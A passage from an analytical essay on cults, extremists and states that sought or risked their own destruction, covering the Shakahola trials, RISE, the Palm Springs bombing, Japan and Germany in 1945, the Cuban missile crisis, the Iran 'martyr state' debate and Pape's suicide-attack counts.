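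The evidence of coercion is much stronger here than for Heaven's Gate. Enos Amanya, who was head of security in the forest, told the court that his duties included stopping people from escaping and enforcing the fast, according to the Kenyan newspaper Nation. He described armed enforcers who beat and tied up people who questioned orders. Amanya had made a plea bargain, which gave him a reason to please the prosecutors, but other testimony supports him. Mwakilishi reported that, according to witnesses, the fasting was voluntary at first and then became compulsory. In addition, 28 rescued children gave statements about forced starvation.

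The defendants said they had come to buy land and had fasted of their own free will. One mother told a court that her six dead children had fasted willingly and dug their own graves (Muia, 2026, *Shakahola massacre case*). The judge in the murder trial, Diana Kavedza, rejected this defence because the children were all under 16. She found that 183 of the 191 victims in that trial had starved and that the other eight had been killed directly. Some of the killers seemed to believe what they preached. Several had lost their own children and told the court they were ready to fast to death as well.

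Kenyan courts delivered four sets of convictions against Mackenzie in the autumn of 2026:

| Date | Case | Outcome for Mackenzie |
|---|---|---|
| 19 October | Murder of 190 children and one adult | Guilty; 200 years in prison, imposed on 6 November |
| 25 November | Assault and cruelty to children | Guilty |
| 26 November | Terrorism, including radicalisation | Guilty on all five counts |
| 27 November | Manslaughter of adult followers | Guilty on 123 counts, not guilty on 115 |

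At the end of November he had not yet been sentenced for the last three. IBTimes UK's *Kenyan 'Doomsday' Cult Leader Guilty of 191 Murders Convicted Over 123 More* reported that his lawyers planned to appeal against the manslaughter verdict. The same court acquitted 60 other defendants, and prosecutors have said they will challenge those acquittals.

The manslaughter verdict bears on whether Mackenzie's followers consented. According to Kahawatungu's *Mackenzie, 29 others convicted of manslaughter in Shakahola saga* (2026), the judge found that Mackenzie had systematically persuaded them to fast until they died, and convicted about ten other defendants as parties to a suicide pact. A suicide pact implies some agreement among the adults. The court could accept that many of them had agreed and still hold Mackenzie responsible, because he directed them and chose the order.

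Mackenzie's arrest may not have ended the deaths. Prosecutors have charged him and Shallyne Temba, whom Nation calls a self-styled priestess, over 52 deaths in another part of the same county in 2025, two years after the police cleared Shakahola. He has pleaded not guilty. If the charges are true, the movement, like the Solar Temple, continued after the removal of its leader.

The authorities had missed earlier chances to stop Mackenzie. A court acquitted him of radicalisation after an arrest in 2017, and he got bail after being arrested again in 2019 over the deaths of two children. His group needed little skill to avoid official attention, because it was remote, poor and religious and harmed mainly its own members.

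### RISE

The people who have wanted to end humanity look very different from the groups that committed mass suicide. RISE, which hoped to repopulate the Earth with a few like-minded survivors, consisted of two students in Chicago and a handful of recruits. Allen Schwandner, 19, supplied most of the ideas. Steven Pera, 18, knew some microbiology and grew bacteria in a hospital laboratory to which he had access.

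They first planned to kill the whole human race, but practical difficulties led them to consider only the states around Chicago, and finally to settle on attacking the city's water supply. In January 1972 two of the recruits became frightened and went to the authorities, and the police arrested Schwandner and Pera before they had attacked anyone. City officials said that ordinary water treatment would have killed the bacteria. Both men fled to Cuba while on bail. Schwandner died there, and Pera eventually returned to the United States and received probation.

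RISE got further than most people with such aims because it had cultures of dangerous bacteria, but it was nowhere near able to kill a city's population, let alone humanity. It failed as the earlier arithmetic about leaks would suggest. The group had fewer than a dozen members and lost two of them within months, once it became clear that the leaders were serious. Recruits who join an exciting conspiracy may not share its final goal, and they often realise this only when preparations begin.

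### The Gaia Liberation Front and its neighbours

The Gaia Liberation Front was probably never a group and may have involved only one person. Its manifesto circulated on the early internet under the pen name Geophilus, with help from the Church of Euthanasia, an American organisation known for provocative performances. The manifesto discusses various ways to remove humans without harming other forms of life. There is no public evidence of members, money, a laboratory or an attack.

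Other environmentalists have expressed similar wishes. Kallenborn and Ackerman cite a 1989 notice in the *Earth First! Journal*, the magazine of a radical environmental movement, that asked for research on a virus to eliminate humans and no other species. The notice used a mock Latin name for humanity, which suggests it was a joke, though perhaps not entirely. They also cite the Finnish writer Pentti Linkola, who said he would sacrifice himself without hesitation if pressing a button would make millions of people die. Linkola lived to 87, mostly as a fisherman, and never tried to cause such deaths, which shows that a person can sincerely approve of a catastrophe without acting to bring it about.

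### The Palm Springs bombing

On 17 May 2025, Guy Edward Bartkus, a 25-year-old Californian, set off a car bomb outside a fertility clinic in Palm Springs. The explosion killed him and injured four other people, but the clinic's embryos survived.

Bartkus held that life should not be created, because nobody can consent to being born and living things suffer. In a recording he left behind, he said he was "angry that I exist". He called himself a pro-mortalist, someone who thinks death is better than life. Pro-mortalism goes well beyond antinatalism, the view that it is wrong to have children, which many people hold without wishing anyone dead. His material also drew on negative utilitarianism, a philosophy that Kallenborn and Ackerman had not found in any violent group when they wrote in 2023. His attack is therefore the closest thing so far to violence by a follower of that philosophy. But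 a close friend of his had recently died, and he may have wanted to die for reasons that had little to do with philosophy.

The bomber probably had one helper. Prosecutors charged Daniel Park, a Washington state man who shared his views, with supplying chemicals for the bomb. Park died in custody in June 2025, before any trial. The two had met online, where a person with a very rare belief can find the few others who hold it.

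An FBI official said the bombing was probably the biggest the bureau had dealt with in Southern California. But the attack looks more like a protest against birth than a first step towards extinction, because Bartkus chose a target with symbolic value, and destroying one clinic would have had no measurable effect on the world's population.

### Torres's survey of individuals

In 2018 Torres published a survey of people who had wished humanity dead, based on their writings and actions. Eric Harris, one of the best-known, and a fellow student killed 13 people at Columbine High School in Colorado in 1999. Harris wrote in his journal that mankind should die and nobody should survive. The two had also planted bombs that could have killed hundreds, but the bombs failed to explode.

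The survey shows that such wishes are real. Harris was writing in a private journal, so he was not simply trying to frighten the public, and he was willing to die. It is less clear whether people like him have a settled goal. Pekka-Eric Auvinen, who killed eight people at his Finnish school in 2007, declared that the human race was worth only killing, but he also wrote about removing the unfit, which implies sparing the rest. Both may have been exaggerating their hatred of the people around them.

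Such a survey cannot measure how common the wish is. Torres looked for people who had expressed it, and most of them were noticed because they had killed someone. The survey would probably miss people who had the same wish but never acted on it, as well as those who made serious preparations in secret. The second omission is more worrying, because a capable person with this goal would have good reasons not to write about it.

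### Does the goal limit the capability?

Set side by side, the cases seem to show a clear pattern:

| Case | People involved | Deaths | Outsiders or defectors among the dead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peoples Temple | About 1,000 in Guyana | 918 | Four outsiders and a departing member |
| Solar Temple | About 440 at its peak | 74 | Seven or eight "traitors" |
| Heaven's Gate | 39 | 39 | None |
| Shakahola | Hundreds in the forest | More than 400 | None known from outside the church |
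| RISE | Two leaders and a few recruits | None | None |
| Gaia Liberation Front | Possibly one | None | None |
| Palm Springs | One bomber, one alleged helper | The bomber | None |

The organised groups mostly killed their own members, and the people who wanted humanity gone killed hardly anyone. If we label the first four cases organised and the last three not, the labels exactly match the difference in goals. Shuffling the labels at random among the seven cases would produce this match only once in 35 times (about 3 per cent), which might suggest that the goal of human extinction and a lack of capability go together.

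That conclusion would be a mistake because of how the cases were selected. The first four were included because many people died together, and gathering many people in one place and keeping them there takes some organisation. Three friends who died together for the same beliefs would not have become a famous case. These groups were also selected because they killed their own members, so the fact that they did so is not a finding. The last three were included because of what someone wrote or said, which anyone can do.

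A better comparison would be with radical groups in general, most of which are small and badly run. Suppose that only one in four is well organised, whatever its goal. The chance that three groups picked at random would all be badly organised is then 0.75<sup>3</sup>, or 42 per cent. Finding three badly organised groups that seek human extinction would therefore not be surprising, even if the goal had no effect on capability.

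There are still reasons to think that a group's goal has some effect on how easily it can organise. Each of the mass suicide groups offered its members a personal reward, such as a place in heaven or a new body, along with the daily company of fellow believers. RISE offered survival to a select group, and it found a few recruits. It is hard to build an organisation around a programme like the Gaia Liberation Front's, because supporters gain only the satisfaction of being right and would have to accept the deaths of everyone they love.

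Killing all of humanity is also far harder than killing one's own followers. A leader who wants his followers dead mainly needs their obedience, which he may already have. To kill everyone else, he needs scientific skill and a way to reach people who do not obey him. Peoples Temple and RISE could have been equally competent and still had very different results. The death tolls therefore exaggerate the difference in capability between the two sets of groups, though the groups did differ in size, money and how long they lasted.

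Some groups that committed mass suicide also murdered other people. Peoples Temple gunmen killed outsiders at the airstrip near Jonestown, and the Solar Temple's leaders had people they considered traitors hunted down and murdered. Both groups attacked others first, and their loyal members died within hours or days. The targets were people who threatened to expose or abandon the group, and neither group tried to kill strangers on a large scale. But both cases show that people preparing to die can first carry out a planned attack on others, with no concern for punishment.

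Aum is the largest exception, since it was rich and organised and wanted most of the world to perish. Kallenborn and Ackerman also point to the Covenant, the Sword and the Arm of the Lord, an American white supremacist group that expected the end of the world. It had an armed compound in Arkansas and a large store of poison, which some members hoped to put in a city's water supply. When federal agents surrounded the compound in 1985, its leader negotiated for a few days, then surrendered and went to prison, although he had weapons, followers and a prophecy of a final battle.

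## Case histories of states that risked or sought their own destruction

A state can do far more damage than any sect, so a government that valued some goal above its country's survival would be the most dangerous actor. The governments of Japan in 1944 and 1945, Germany in March 1945 and Cuba in October 1962 came close enough to provide evidence. Leaders often risk ruin in war because they hope to win, so taking that risk doesn't by itself show that a government had a self-destructive goal. In all three countries, what the leader wanted differed from what soldiers and officials did, and from what happened.

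### Japan, 1944 to 1945

The Japanese navy began organised suicide attacks in October 1944, during the American invasion of the Philippines. Vice Admiral Takijiro Onishi had few aircraft left, and most of his pilots had too little training to bomb a ship and return. He therefore had them crash aircraft loaded with bombs into American ships. These kamikaze attacks continued until the end of the war and killed between 3,000 and 4,000 Japanese airmen and several thousand Allied sailors.

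The suicide attacks made military sense. As an invented example, suppose half the pilots on ordinary attacks never return and only one in 50 hits a ship, so 25 pilots are lost for each hit. If every suicide pilot dies but one in seven hits a ship, only seven are lost for each hit. An organisation that wants to win can therefore choose suicide attacks to save lives and aircraft. The pilots' own wishes varied. Many had formally volunteered, but under heavy pressure, and some student pilots' diaries show how little they wanted to die.

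Japan's plan for a final battle on the home islands is a harder case. The army and navy correctly expected the Americans to land on the southern island of Kyushu in the autumn of 1945. They moved hundreds of thousands of troops there and kept thousands of aircraft for suicide attacks on the landing fleet. A law passed in June made men aged 15 to 60 and women aged 17 to 40 liable for service in a civilian militia, and some of them trained with bamboo spears. Propaganda called for the glorious death of the hundred million, meaning the whole nation.

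Although the slogan literally describes national suicide, the planners wanted to make the first landing so bloody that the United States would offer better terms than unconditional surrender. They were risking the lives of the population, and most of them hoped that this would save the state.

A few Japanese leaders spoke as if they would accept national extinction. General Korechika Anami, the army minister, reportedly asked whether it would not be wonderful for the whole nation to perish like a beautiful flower. In August 1945, Vice Admiral Takijiro Onishi argued that Japan could still win if it was ready to sacrifice 20 million lives.

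On 9 August, three days after the atomic bombing of Hiroshima and hours after the Soviet Union invaded Manchuria, the six members of Japan's Supreme War Council split evenly over the terms of surrender. Three would surrender if Japan could keep its emperor. The other three, War Minister Anami and the two chiefs of staff, also wanted Japan to disarm its own troops, try its own war criminals and avoid or limit an occupation. Even these hardliners named terms on which they would stop fighting, which people set on dying would not have done. Emperor Hirohito sided with the first group that night and again on 14 August. Historians still disagree about why. Richard Frank puts more weight on the atomic bombs, and Tsuyoshi Hasegawa on the Soviet invasion.

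On the night of 14 August a group of army officers tried to stop the surrender. They murdered the commander of the Imperial Guards division, forged orders in his name, occupied the palace grounds and searched for the recording of the emperor's announcement. Anami and other senior generals refused to join them, and the revolt collapsed by morning. Anami killed himself that morning and Onishi did so the next day, but neither tried to make the nation die with him.

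The decision to surrender, which prevented the final battle, came from the top rather than from subordinates who wanted to live. Some of the strongest resistance to peace came from officers in the middle ranks. Millions of soldiers, many of whom had been ready to die on the emperor's orders, then obeyed his order to stop fighting. They laid down their arms within weeks, including large forces in China that had not lost their own battles.

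### Germany, March 1945

On 19 March 1945 Adolf Hitler ordered the destruction of all transport, communications, industry, supplies and other property in Germany that the enemy could use. American troops had crossed the Rhine, and Soviet troops were about 40 miles from Berlin. Historians often call the order the Nero Decree, after the emperor who supposedly burned Rome.

The order alone doesn't prove that Hitler wanted to destroy his own nation, because retreating armies often destroy what the enemy could use, as the German army had done on a huge scale in the Soviet Union. Better evidence comes from Albert Speer, the armaments minister, who reported that Hitler told him at about the same time that if the war was lost, the German people would be lost too. According to Speer, Hitler said there was no need to preserve what the people would require for even the most basic existence, because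 they had proved to be the weaker nation.

Speer is a self-interested witness, but he put these words in a letter to Hitler on 29 March, when a false quotation would have been dangerous. Hitler had also said something similar in November 1941, when Germany was still winning. He told the Danish and Croatian foreign ministers that if the Germans were no longer strong enough to make sacrifices for their existence, they deserved to perish, and that he would shed no tears for them. His contempt for a defeated Germany was therefore probably sincere.

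Most of Germany's industry survived. At the end of March, Speer persuaded Hitler to let the armaments ministry control how officials carried out the demolition order in factories, and to accept that they could sometimes disable a plant temporarily instead of destroying it. Speer then used this authority to prevent demolitions. Factory owners, mayors, workers, army officers and some regional party leaders also protected what they would need after the war. The army still blew up many bridges.

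At his trial in Nuremberg, and later in his bestselling memoirs, Speer presented himself as the man who had saved the basis of German life. He also claimed that he had planned to kill Hitler with poison gas. Historians have become much more sceptical of him. Heinrich Schwendemann drew attention to a memorandum of 18 March 1945 in which Speer called for drastic measures to defend Germany at the Rhine and the Oder, which would have prolonged the killing. Speer probably did obstruct the order, but it would have met wide resistance without him, because many owners and officials had their own reasons to disobey.

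The people who saved the factories did not stop the war, and more than a million German soldiers died in 1945, when few people could still have expected victory. The wish to live led people to sabotage Hitler's demolition order, but fear of execution kept them obeying his other orders. One reason for the difference is that sabotage was easier to hide. An official could quietly fail to blow up a waterworks and blame a shortage of explosives, but deserting or hanging out a white flag was visible, and in the last weeks the regime shot or hanged many people for doing either.

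### Cuba, October 1962

In October 1962 American aircraft photographed Soviet nuclear missile sites in Cuba. President John F. Kennedy ordered a naval blockade of the island and demanded that the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, remove the missiles. Cuba's leader, Fidel Castro, had been expecting an American invasion since April 1961, when a landing by American-backed Cuban exiles at the Bay of Pigs failed.

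In *Telegram from Fidel Castro to N. S. Khrushchev* (1962), Castro predicted an American attack within 24 to 72 hours, more likely an air strike than an invasion. He wrote that if the Americans invaded in order to occupy Cuba, the Soviet Union must not let them then launch a nuclear strike against it. He said that would be the time to remove the danger, in self-defence, however terrible the decision might be.

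The Soviet ambassador, Aleksandr Alekseev, was with Castro while he composed these sentences. Alekseev (1962), in *Ciphered Telegram from Ambassador to Cuba Alekseev to the Central Committee*, recalled that Castro arrived at about 2 a.m. on 27 October, stayed until 7 a.m. and dictated the text dozens of times. Alekseev could not tell what he meant and asked whether he wanted the Soviet Union to strike first. Castro replied that he did not want to say so directly, but that if the Americans attacked Cuba, the Soviet Union should not wait for their first nuclear blow and should wipe them off the face of the earth. Castro put the chance that the attack would not come at only 5 per cent.

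Khrushchev called the proposal insane, according to his son Sergei, who is quoted in *Dark Beyond Darkness* (Blight and Lang, 2018). He complained that Castro was ready to die himself and wanted to drag the Soviet Union with him. His letter to Castro of 30 October, which appears in *Cuban Missile Crisis* (Castro and Khrushchev, 2015), was gentler. He wrote that the proposal was wrong because it would have started a world war in which the Cuban people would have "perished heroically", and that Communists did not struggle against imperialism in order to die. By then he had agreed to withdraw the missiles in return for an American promise not to invade Cuba.

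Castro protested that Khrushchev had misread him. *Cable from Soviet Ambassador to Cuba Alekseev to USSR Foreign Ministry* (1962) records him telling Alekseev that he had meant a strike only if the Americans attacked Cuba and Soviet soldiers were dying alongside Cubans. He suspected a bad translation, but Alekseev showed him the drafts and the text sent to Moscow, and Castro saw that they matched. Castro was right that his proposal was conditional. Khrushchev left the condition out of both his reply and his memoirs, where he claimed that Castro had wanted a strike to save the missiles from destruction. But Castro thought the Americans might meet the condition within days.

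James Blight and janet Lang organised conferences at which Castro and former American and Soviet officials compared their memories of the crisis. They conclude that Castro was neither mad nor suicidal. He believed that the Americans would destroy Cuba whatever he did, so Cuba had nothing more to lose from a nuclear strike on the United States. Much of the language of martyrdom in their account comes from the commentary they place between the paragraphs of his letter. Castro wrote of high morale and of hoping for peace until the last moment. But at their 1992 conference in Havana, he said that everyone in Cuba had been resigned to disappearing.

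Castro was partly wrong about American intentions. Just after the conference, he privately asked Robert McNamara, Kennedy's defence secretary, whether the United States would have invaded if Cuba had refused the missiles. McNamara said no, according to Blight and Lang's article for The Nation, *The Cuban Missile Crisis at 55*. Castro's fear of an imminent attack was better founded once the missiles had arrived. McNamara recalled in Arms Control Today's *The Cuban Missile Crisis* that on 27 October the American military chiefs recommended an air strike in two days and an invasion a week after that, and that most of Kennedy's civilian advisers agreed.

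If Castro thought Cuba was doomed anyway, his letter is weak evidence that he valued something above survival. His letter to Khrushchev of 31 October is stronger evidence. In it he said that the Cubans had known a nuclear war would annihilate them, and had still not asked Khrushchev to withdraw the missiles or yield (reprinted in dwkcommentaries' *Fidel Castro—Nikita Khrushchev Messages During the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962*). Withdrawing the missiles ended the crisis. Castro did not want Cuba destroyed, but he seems to have preferred a high risk of ruin to what he saw as a humiliating surrender. This makes him more like the temperance union that would not compromise than like Aum's leader.

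In 1992 McNamara asked Castro whether he would have recommended using the nuclear weapons. Castro said he would have agreed to it, although he had been certain that an invasion would lead to nuclear war and that Cuba would not survive. He was speaking 30 years after the crisis, as the host of a conference, and may have wanted to sound resolute. Blight and Lang believe him and claim that the Cubans would have used the weapons if they had controlled them. But in 2010, when the journalist Jeffrey Goldberg asked Castro about his advice to Khrushchev, he answered that "it wasn't worth it all" (AFP's *Castro regrets moves in 1962 missile crisis* (2010)).

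Cuba survived partly because Castro did not control the nuclear weapons on the island. The Soviet Union had shipped 162 warheads there and kept them under its own command. According to a historian's account in dwkcommentaries' *The Cuban Missile Crisis*, Soviet officials had promised to leave Cuba nearly 100 short-range nuclear weapons, and reversed the decision in November only after Khrushchev's envoy, Anastas Mikoyan, judged it a dangerous mistake.

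### When do subordinates act as a brake?

In Germany, a leader with a death wish ran into subordinates who wanted to live, but subordinates do not always put survival first. Japan's junior officers tried to keep the war going, and many of the Soviet soldiers in Cuba were prepared to die there. According to Blight and Lang, their commanders had them change out of civilian clothes so that they could die in Soviet uniform.

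Disobedience was easier in Germany because the order needed the help of thousands of people, who had weeks to stall. They also expected to be alive under Allied occupation a month later, so they had a future to protect, and the regime was losing its power to punish them.

The number of people matters most when all of them have to cooperate. Suppose an order needs the help of 20 people, each of whom has an 80 per cent chance of obeying. If they decide independently, the chance that all 20 obey is 0.8<sup>20</sup>, or about 1 per cent. If the order needs only three people, the chance is 51 per cent. A technology that replaced 17 of the 20 would make the order much more likely to be carried out, even if nobody became more obedient.

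In the 1980s the Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter that would let a few officers in a bunker launch the country's missiles if an attack had killed its leaders. Its designers wanted to guarantee retaliation, and it may have made Soviet leaders less hasty, because they would not have to launch on the first warning. But the decision would have rested with those few officers, who would have had good reason to think that their families were already dead.

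Involving more people can also increase the risk if any one of them can act alone. If ten commanders each have a 5 per cent chance of using a weapon without permission, the chance that at least one of them does so is about 40 per cent. This was a real danger in Cuba. On 27 October a Soviet general, Stepan Grechko, urged on by the Cubans, authorised his troops to shoot down an American reconnaissance aircraft against Khrushchev's orders. The pilot died, and McNamara and his colleagues mistook the attack for a deliberate escalation by Moscow.

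Subordinates who want to live may still help carry out a self-destructive order. Like Aum's technicians, they may not know what they are helping to do. They may also fear punishment more than the consequences of the order, or think they will die whatever they do. This last belief is especially dangerous in a nuclear crisis, because missile crews may have only minutes to decide, and if they believe enemy missiles are on their way, refusing to launch may seem unlikely to save them.

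### The "martyr state" debate

The argument that a government might not fear destruction has influenced politics most in the case of Iran. Most Iranians are Twelver Shia Muslims, who believe that the twelfth imam, a religious leader who disappeared in the ninth century, will return and bring justice to the world. Shia tradition also honours martyrs, above all the Prophet Muhammad's grandson Husayn, who died at the battle of Karbala in 680. Mahmoud Ahmadinejad, who became president in 2005, often spoke about the imam's return, and some Western writers concluded from this that Iran's leaders might welcome an apocalyptic war.

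The historian Bernard Lewis made the best-known version of this argument in the *Wall Street Journal* in August 2006. He argued that the threat of mutual destruction, which had restrained both sides during the Cold War, would be an inducement to people with Ahmadinejad's beliefs. He also warned that Iran might do something dramatic on 22 August, a significant date in the Islamic calendar that year, but the day passed quietly. The failed warning is a reason to distrust predictions based on doctrine alone, though it does not refute his general claim.

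Others focused on how many deaths Iran's leaders would tolerate. Michael Oren, who became Israel's ambassador to the United States in 2009, wrote that some Israeli experts thought those leaders might sacrifice half of all Iranians to eradicate Israel. Grotto (2009) examined these claims in *Is Iran a Martyr State?* and found that they had become conventional wisdom through repetition, without real evidence. He also argued that no government in recorded history has wilfully pursued policies that it knew would directly cause its own destruction. Scoblete (2013) quotes this passage in *How Bad Arguments About Iran Spread*.

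Critics of the martyr-state view also argue that its supporters rely on speeches by Ahmadinejad, who did not control Iran's foreign policy. The constitution gives the final say on foreign policy to the supreme leader, who at that time was Ayatollah Ali Khamenei. The American Conservative's *Myth of the "Martyr State"* makes this point by drawing on the analyst Matt Duss, who cited Mehdi Khalaji, a scholar trained in the seminaries of Qom. This is a strong objection to using Ahmadinejad's speeches as evidence, but it doesn't rule out a future supreme leader who shares his views.

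The best evidence about the Iranian regime's priorities comes from its war with Iraq between 1980 and 1988. Iran sent large numbers of poorly trained volunteers, some of them teenagers, in frontal attacks and across minefields, and its leaders promised them paradise. So the government was willing to sacrifice believers' lives on a large scale. But in January 1988 Ayatollah Ruhollah Khomeini, the founder of the Islamic Republic, ruled that preserving the Islamic state took priority even over prayer, fasting and pilgrimage. He had sworn to fight until victory, but that July, when the war was going badly and threatened the state, he accepted a ceasefire, which he compared to drinking poison.

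Grotto's historical claim holds up fairly well against the cases of Japan, Germany and Cuba. Japan's leaders hoped for better terms, Hitler issued his order when his government was already collapsing, and Castro thought the Americans were about to destroy Cuba anyway. But the claim applies only to governments that know what will happen. In 1856 and 1857 the Xhosa, in what is now South Africa, killed about 400,000 cattle and destroyed their grain because a teenage prophet, Nongqawuse, said that the dead would then return with new herds and drive out the British settlers. The Xhosa king, Sarhili, supported the killing. Nobody there wanted national ruin, but acting on a sincere religious belief led to it. About 40,000 people starved, and the kingdom never recovered its independence.

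Leaders can gain from appearing fearless, which is also a reason to discount what they say about it. The American historian Victor Davis Hanson pointed out that a head of state who convincingly announces a wish for the apocalypse could, in theory, escape some of the usual rules of deterrence. The American Conservative's *Revisiting The Martyr-State Myth* replies that only those calling for an attack on Iran seem convinced, which, if true, would make the pose a poor way for Iran to protect itself. But Hanson's point also weakens the martyr-state view, because a prudent leader who wants to frighten his enemies has as much reason to talk about the apocalypse as a sincere believer does.

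The American Conservative's *Iran Still Isn't a Martyr-State* makes the further argument against the view that a medium-sized regional power can hardly be harder to contain than the Soviet Union was. This is less convincing, because the comparison helps only if we already accept that Iran is prudent. Anyone who thinks that Iran's leaders want to die will answer that a small country with no fear of retaliation is harder to deter than a large one that fears it.

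Later scholarship has mostly moved away from the idea of a death wish. In 2012 the political scientist Kenneth Waltz argued that Iranian leaders wanted to survive and that a nuclear-armed Iran might even make the Middle East more stable. Colin Kahl, a former Pentagon official, agreed that they wanted to survive but not that the region would be more stable. He thought a nuclear Iran would probably take more risks through allied militias, and that a crisis might then get out of hand. Vali Nasr's *Iran's Grand Strategy* (2025) traces the country's policy mainly to its fear of foreign domination and its experience of the war with Iraq, and less to religious ideology. On these accounts the main dangers are miscalculation and escalation, which can destroy a government even when its leaders want it to survive.

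Iran's conduct in June 2025 follows this pattern. After Israel and the United States bombed its nuclear sites, Iran gave notice before firing missiles at an American base in Qatar, then accepted a ceasefire. Iran had no nuclear weapon at the time, so the episode cannot show how it would behave with one.

### Two ways to be wrong

A government that wrongly believes its adversary wants to die may start a needless war. In 2002 Kenneth Pollack, a former CIA analyst, argued for invading Iraq partly because he considered Saddam Hussein "unintentionally suicidal". He meant that Saddam misjudged risks so badly that deterrence might fail. The invaders found no stockpiles of chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, and the war and its aftermath killed well over 100,000 people.

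The same belief can also lead people to reject diplomacy. In MESH's debate *Is Iran's regime rational?* (2009), one contributor agreed with the writer Amir Taheri that any policy towards Iran should be judged by whether it helped or hindered regime change. The contributor concluded that foreign countries should not deal with the regime in any way that gave it legitimacy. That would rule out most agreements to limit its nuclear programme, including ones that a regime concerned for its survival might keep.

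Assuming that an opponent will not risk its own ruin leaves a defender exposed. In 1941 Dean Acheson, an American official who helped to cut off Japan's oil, reasoned that no rational Japanese could believe an attack on the United States would bring anything but disaster. Several Japanese leaders did doubt they could win a long war, but they attacked Pearl Harbor anyway because they thought giving in to American demands would ruin Japan more surely.

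Kennedy's advisers nearly made a worse mistake in Cuba. The CIA put the number of Soviet troops on the island at about 5,000, when there were more than 43,000, and doubted that the nuclear warheads had arrived. The advisers also gave little thought to what the Cubans might do. McNamara learned only in 1992 that an invading force would almost certainly have been attacked with nuclear weapons.

The argument over preventive war is hard to settle because it can depend on small differences in the chance of a nuclear attack. Suppose an attack would do 100 times as much harm as a war to prevent it. If the war were certain to remove the danger, it would do less harm on average than waiting only if the chance of an attack were above 1 per cent. If the war removed only a fifth of the danger, the chance would have to be above 5 per cent. An analyst can't tell from sermons and speeches whether the true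 chance is 0.1, 1 or 5 per cent. History is not much help with such small differences either, because only ten states have ever built nuclear weapons.

The calculation also leaves out how the threat affects the adversary. American exercises, sabotage and invasion plans helped convince Castro that Cuba was doomed, and once he believed that, fear of destruction no longer restrained him. The same could happen to any government that expects an attack whatever it does. Khrushchev's bargain gave Cuba some reason to expect to survive, because it included Kennedy's promise not to invade, although Castro did not trust the promise.

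## Counts across many groups: suicide attacks, unconventional weapons and mass killing

Estimating how common self-destructive goals are requires a count across many groups, which case histories cannot provide. Researchers have counted suicide attacks, attacks with biological and chemical weapons, and mass killings, but nobody has counted groups that want to destroy themselves. The existing counts are therefore only indirect evidence, and each depends on rules about what to include.

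### Suicide attacks and the groups behind them

The political scientist Robert Pape (2003), in *The Strategic Logic of Suicide Terrorism*, searched a database of world news for every suicide attack between 1980 and 2001 and found 188. He counted only attacks in which the attackers killed themselves, which excluded gunmen who expected the police to shoot them. He also left out attacks that a government had authorised, such as Iran's human-wave assaults during its war with Iraq.

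Of the 188 attacks, 179 belonged to 16 organised campaigns and nine were isolated. In nearly all the campaigns, the group wanted a democratic government to withdraw its forces from land that the group considered its homeland. Suicide attacks suited this purpose because they killed an average of 13 people each, excluding those of 11 September 2001, while the average terrorist incident killed fewer than one.

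The groups also stopped attacking when they thought stopping would further their aims. In the spring and early summer of 1995, Hamas held back while Palestinian negotiators discussed an Israeli withdrawal from towns in the West Bank. It began a series of suicide attacks in July, when its leaders decided Israel was stalling, and ended the campaign after Israel sped up the withdrawal. One of those leaders, Mahmud al-Zahar, said that "violence is a means, not a goal". He was speaking in public and had reason to sound reasonable, but the timing of the attacks fits what he said.

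### The Tamil Tigers

The Liberation Tigers of Tamil Eelam, who fought for a separate Tamil state in the north and east of Sri Lanka, carried out 75 of the 188 suicide attacks Pape counted, more than any other group. They recruited from a mainly Hindu population and had a partly Marxist ideology, so militant Islam cannot explain their attacks.

The Tamil Tigers were also one of the most capable armed groups of modern times. At their height they ran courts, a police force and a tax system, and had a navy and a few light aircraft. A special unit, the Black Tigers, carried out the suicide attacks, and many ordinary fighters wore cyanide capsules to avoid capture. The group's suicide bombers killed the former Indian prime minister Rajiv Gandhi in 1991 and Sri Lanka's president, Ranasinghe Premadasa, in 1993.

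The Tigers' leaders started and stopped these attacks to suit their political aims. Their first campaign, from July 1990 to November 1994, killed 164 people in 14 attacks, and they suspended it when the government agreed to negotiate. The talks failed, and from April 1995 to October 2000 another 54 attacks killed 629 people without changing Sri Lankan policy.

The end of the war tested whether the Tigers put their cause above their survival. Early in 2009 the Sri Lankan army drove them onto a narrow strip of coast. They refused to surrender for months and shot at civilians who tried to leave, apparently hoping that foreign governments would impose a ceasefire. On 17 May a spokesman announced that they would stop fighting, but it was too late, and the army killed their leader, Velupillai Prabhakaran, within about two days. Their refusal to surrender helped to destroy them, but a group that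 wanted to end would have had no reason to seek a ceasefire. The Tigers readily sacrificed their members for a state in which other Tamils were supposed to live.

### The dispute over Pape's sample

Pape also argued that foreign occupation leads groups to adopt suicide attacks. Ashworth, Clinton and colleagues (2008) objected in *Design, Inference, and the Strategic Logic of Suicide Terrorism* that he could not show this by studying suicide attacks alone. To test the claim, a researcher has to compare the share of suicide attacks among terrorist attacks that aim to end an occupation with the share among attacks that have other aims. Pape knew that 178 of the 188 suicide attacks aimed to end an occupation, but not how many of the other 3,967 terrorist attacks of the period had the same aim.

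The critics worked out what would follow from the two most extreme possibilities:

| How many of the 3,967 other attacks aimed to end an occupation? | Suicide attacks among attacks with that aim | Suicide attacks among the rest |
|---|---|---|
| All | 178 of 4,145 (4%) | 10 of 10 (100%) |
| None | 178 of 178 (100%) | 10 of 3,977 (0.3%) |

Occupation would make suicide attacks much less likely if all the cases without suicide attacks involved occupation, and almost certain if none did. Pape's data are consistent with both extremes and everything in between. Ashworth and colleagues put the limits of the effect at −0.957 and 0.944, on a scale from −1 to 1. The counts in the bottom row give an upper limit of about 0.997, but this does not affect their argument.

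Pape called the charge "simply wrong" in his reply, *Methods and Findings in the Study of Suicide Terrorism* (2008). He said his sample could not be biased because he had collected every suicide attack, and that occupation was a necessary condition for such attacks. Good Authority's *reassessing the reassessment of the logic of suicide terrorism* quotes his further answer that his 2005 book, *Dying to Win*, also examined cases without suicide terrorism.

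In a rejoinder, Ashworth and colleagues imagined a medical examiner who concludes that water is dangerous because all 16 people who died in a town last week had drunk it. They also pointed out that Hezbollah had carried out every suicide attack between 1980 and 1986 whose perpetrators Pape could identify. A researcher using his method in 1986 might have concluded that only Shia extremists would ever carry out suicide attacks, but the Tamil Tigers made their first the following year. They also counted 50 suicide attacks in Pakistan from 2003 onwards, although Pakistan was not a democracy at the time and no foreign democracy was occupying it. The critics thought the 2005 book's list of occupations was incomplete because it included, for instance, the American occupation of Iraq but not the one in Afghanistan.

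Critics are right that Pape's 2003 data cannot show what causes suicide terrorism. But the data can show what groups that use suicide attacks want, because that question concerns only those groups. Most of them wanted territory and a government of their own, and expected to survive as groups to have both.

### How the numbers have changed

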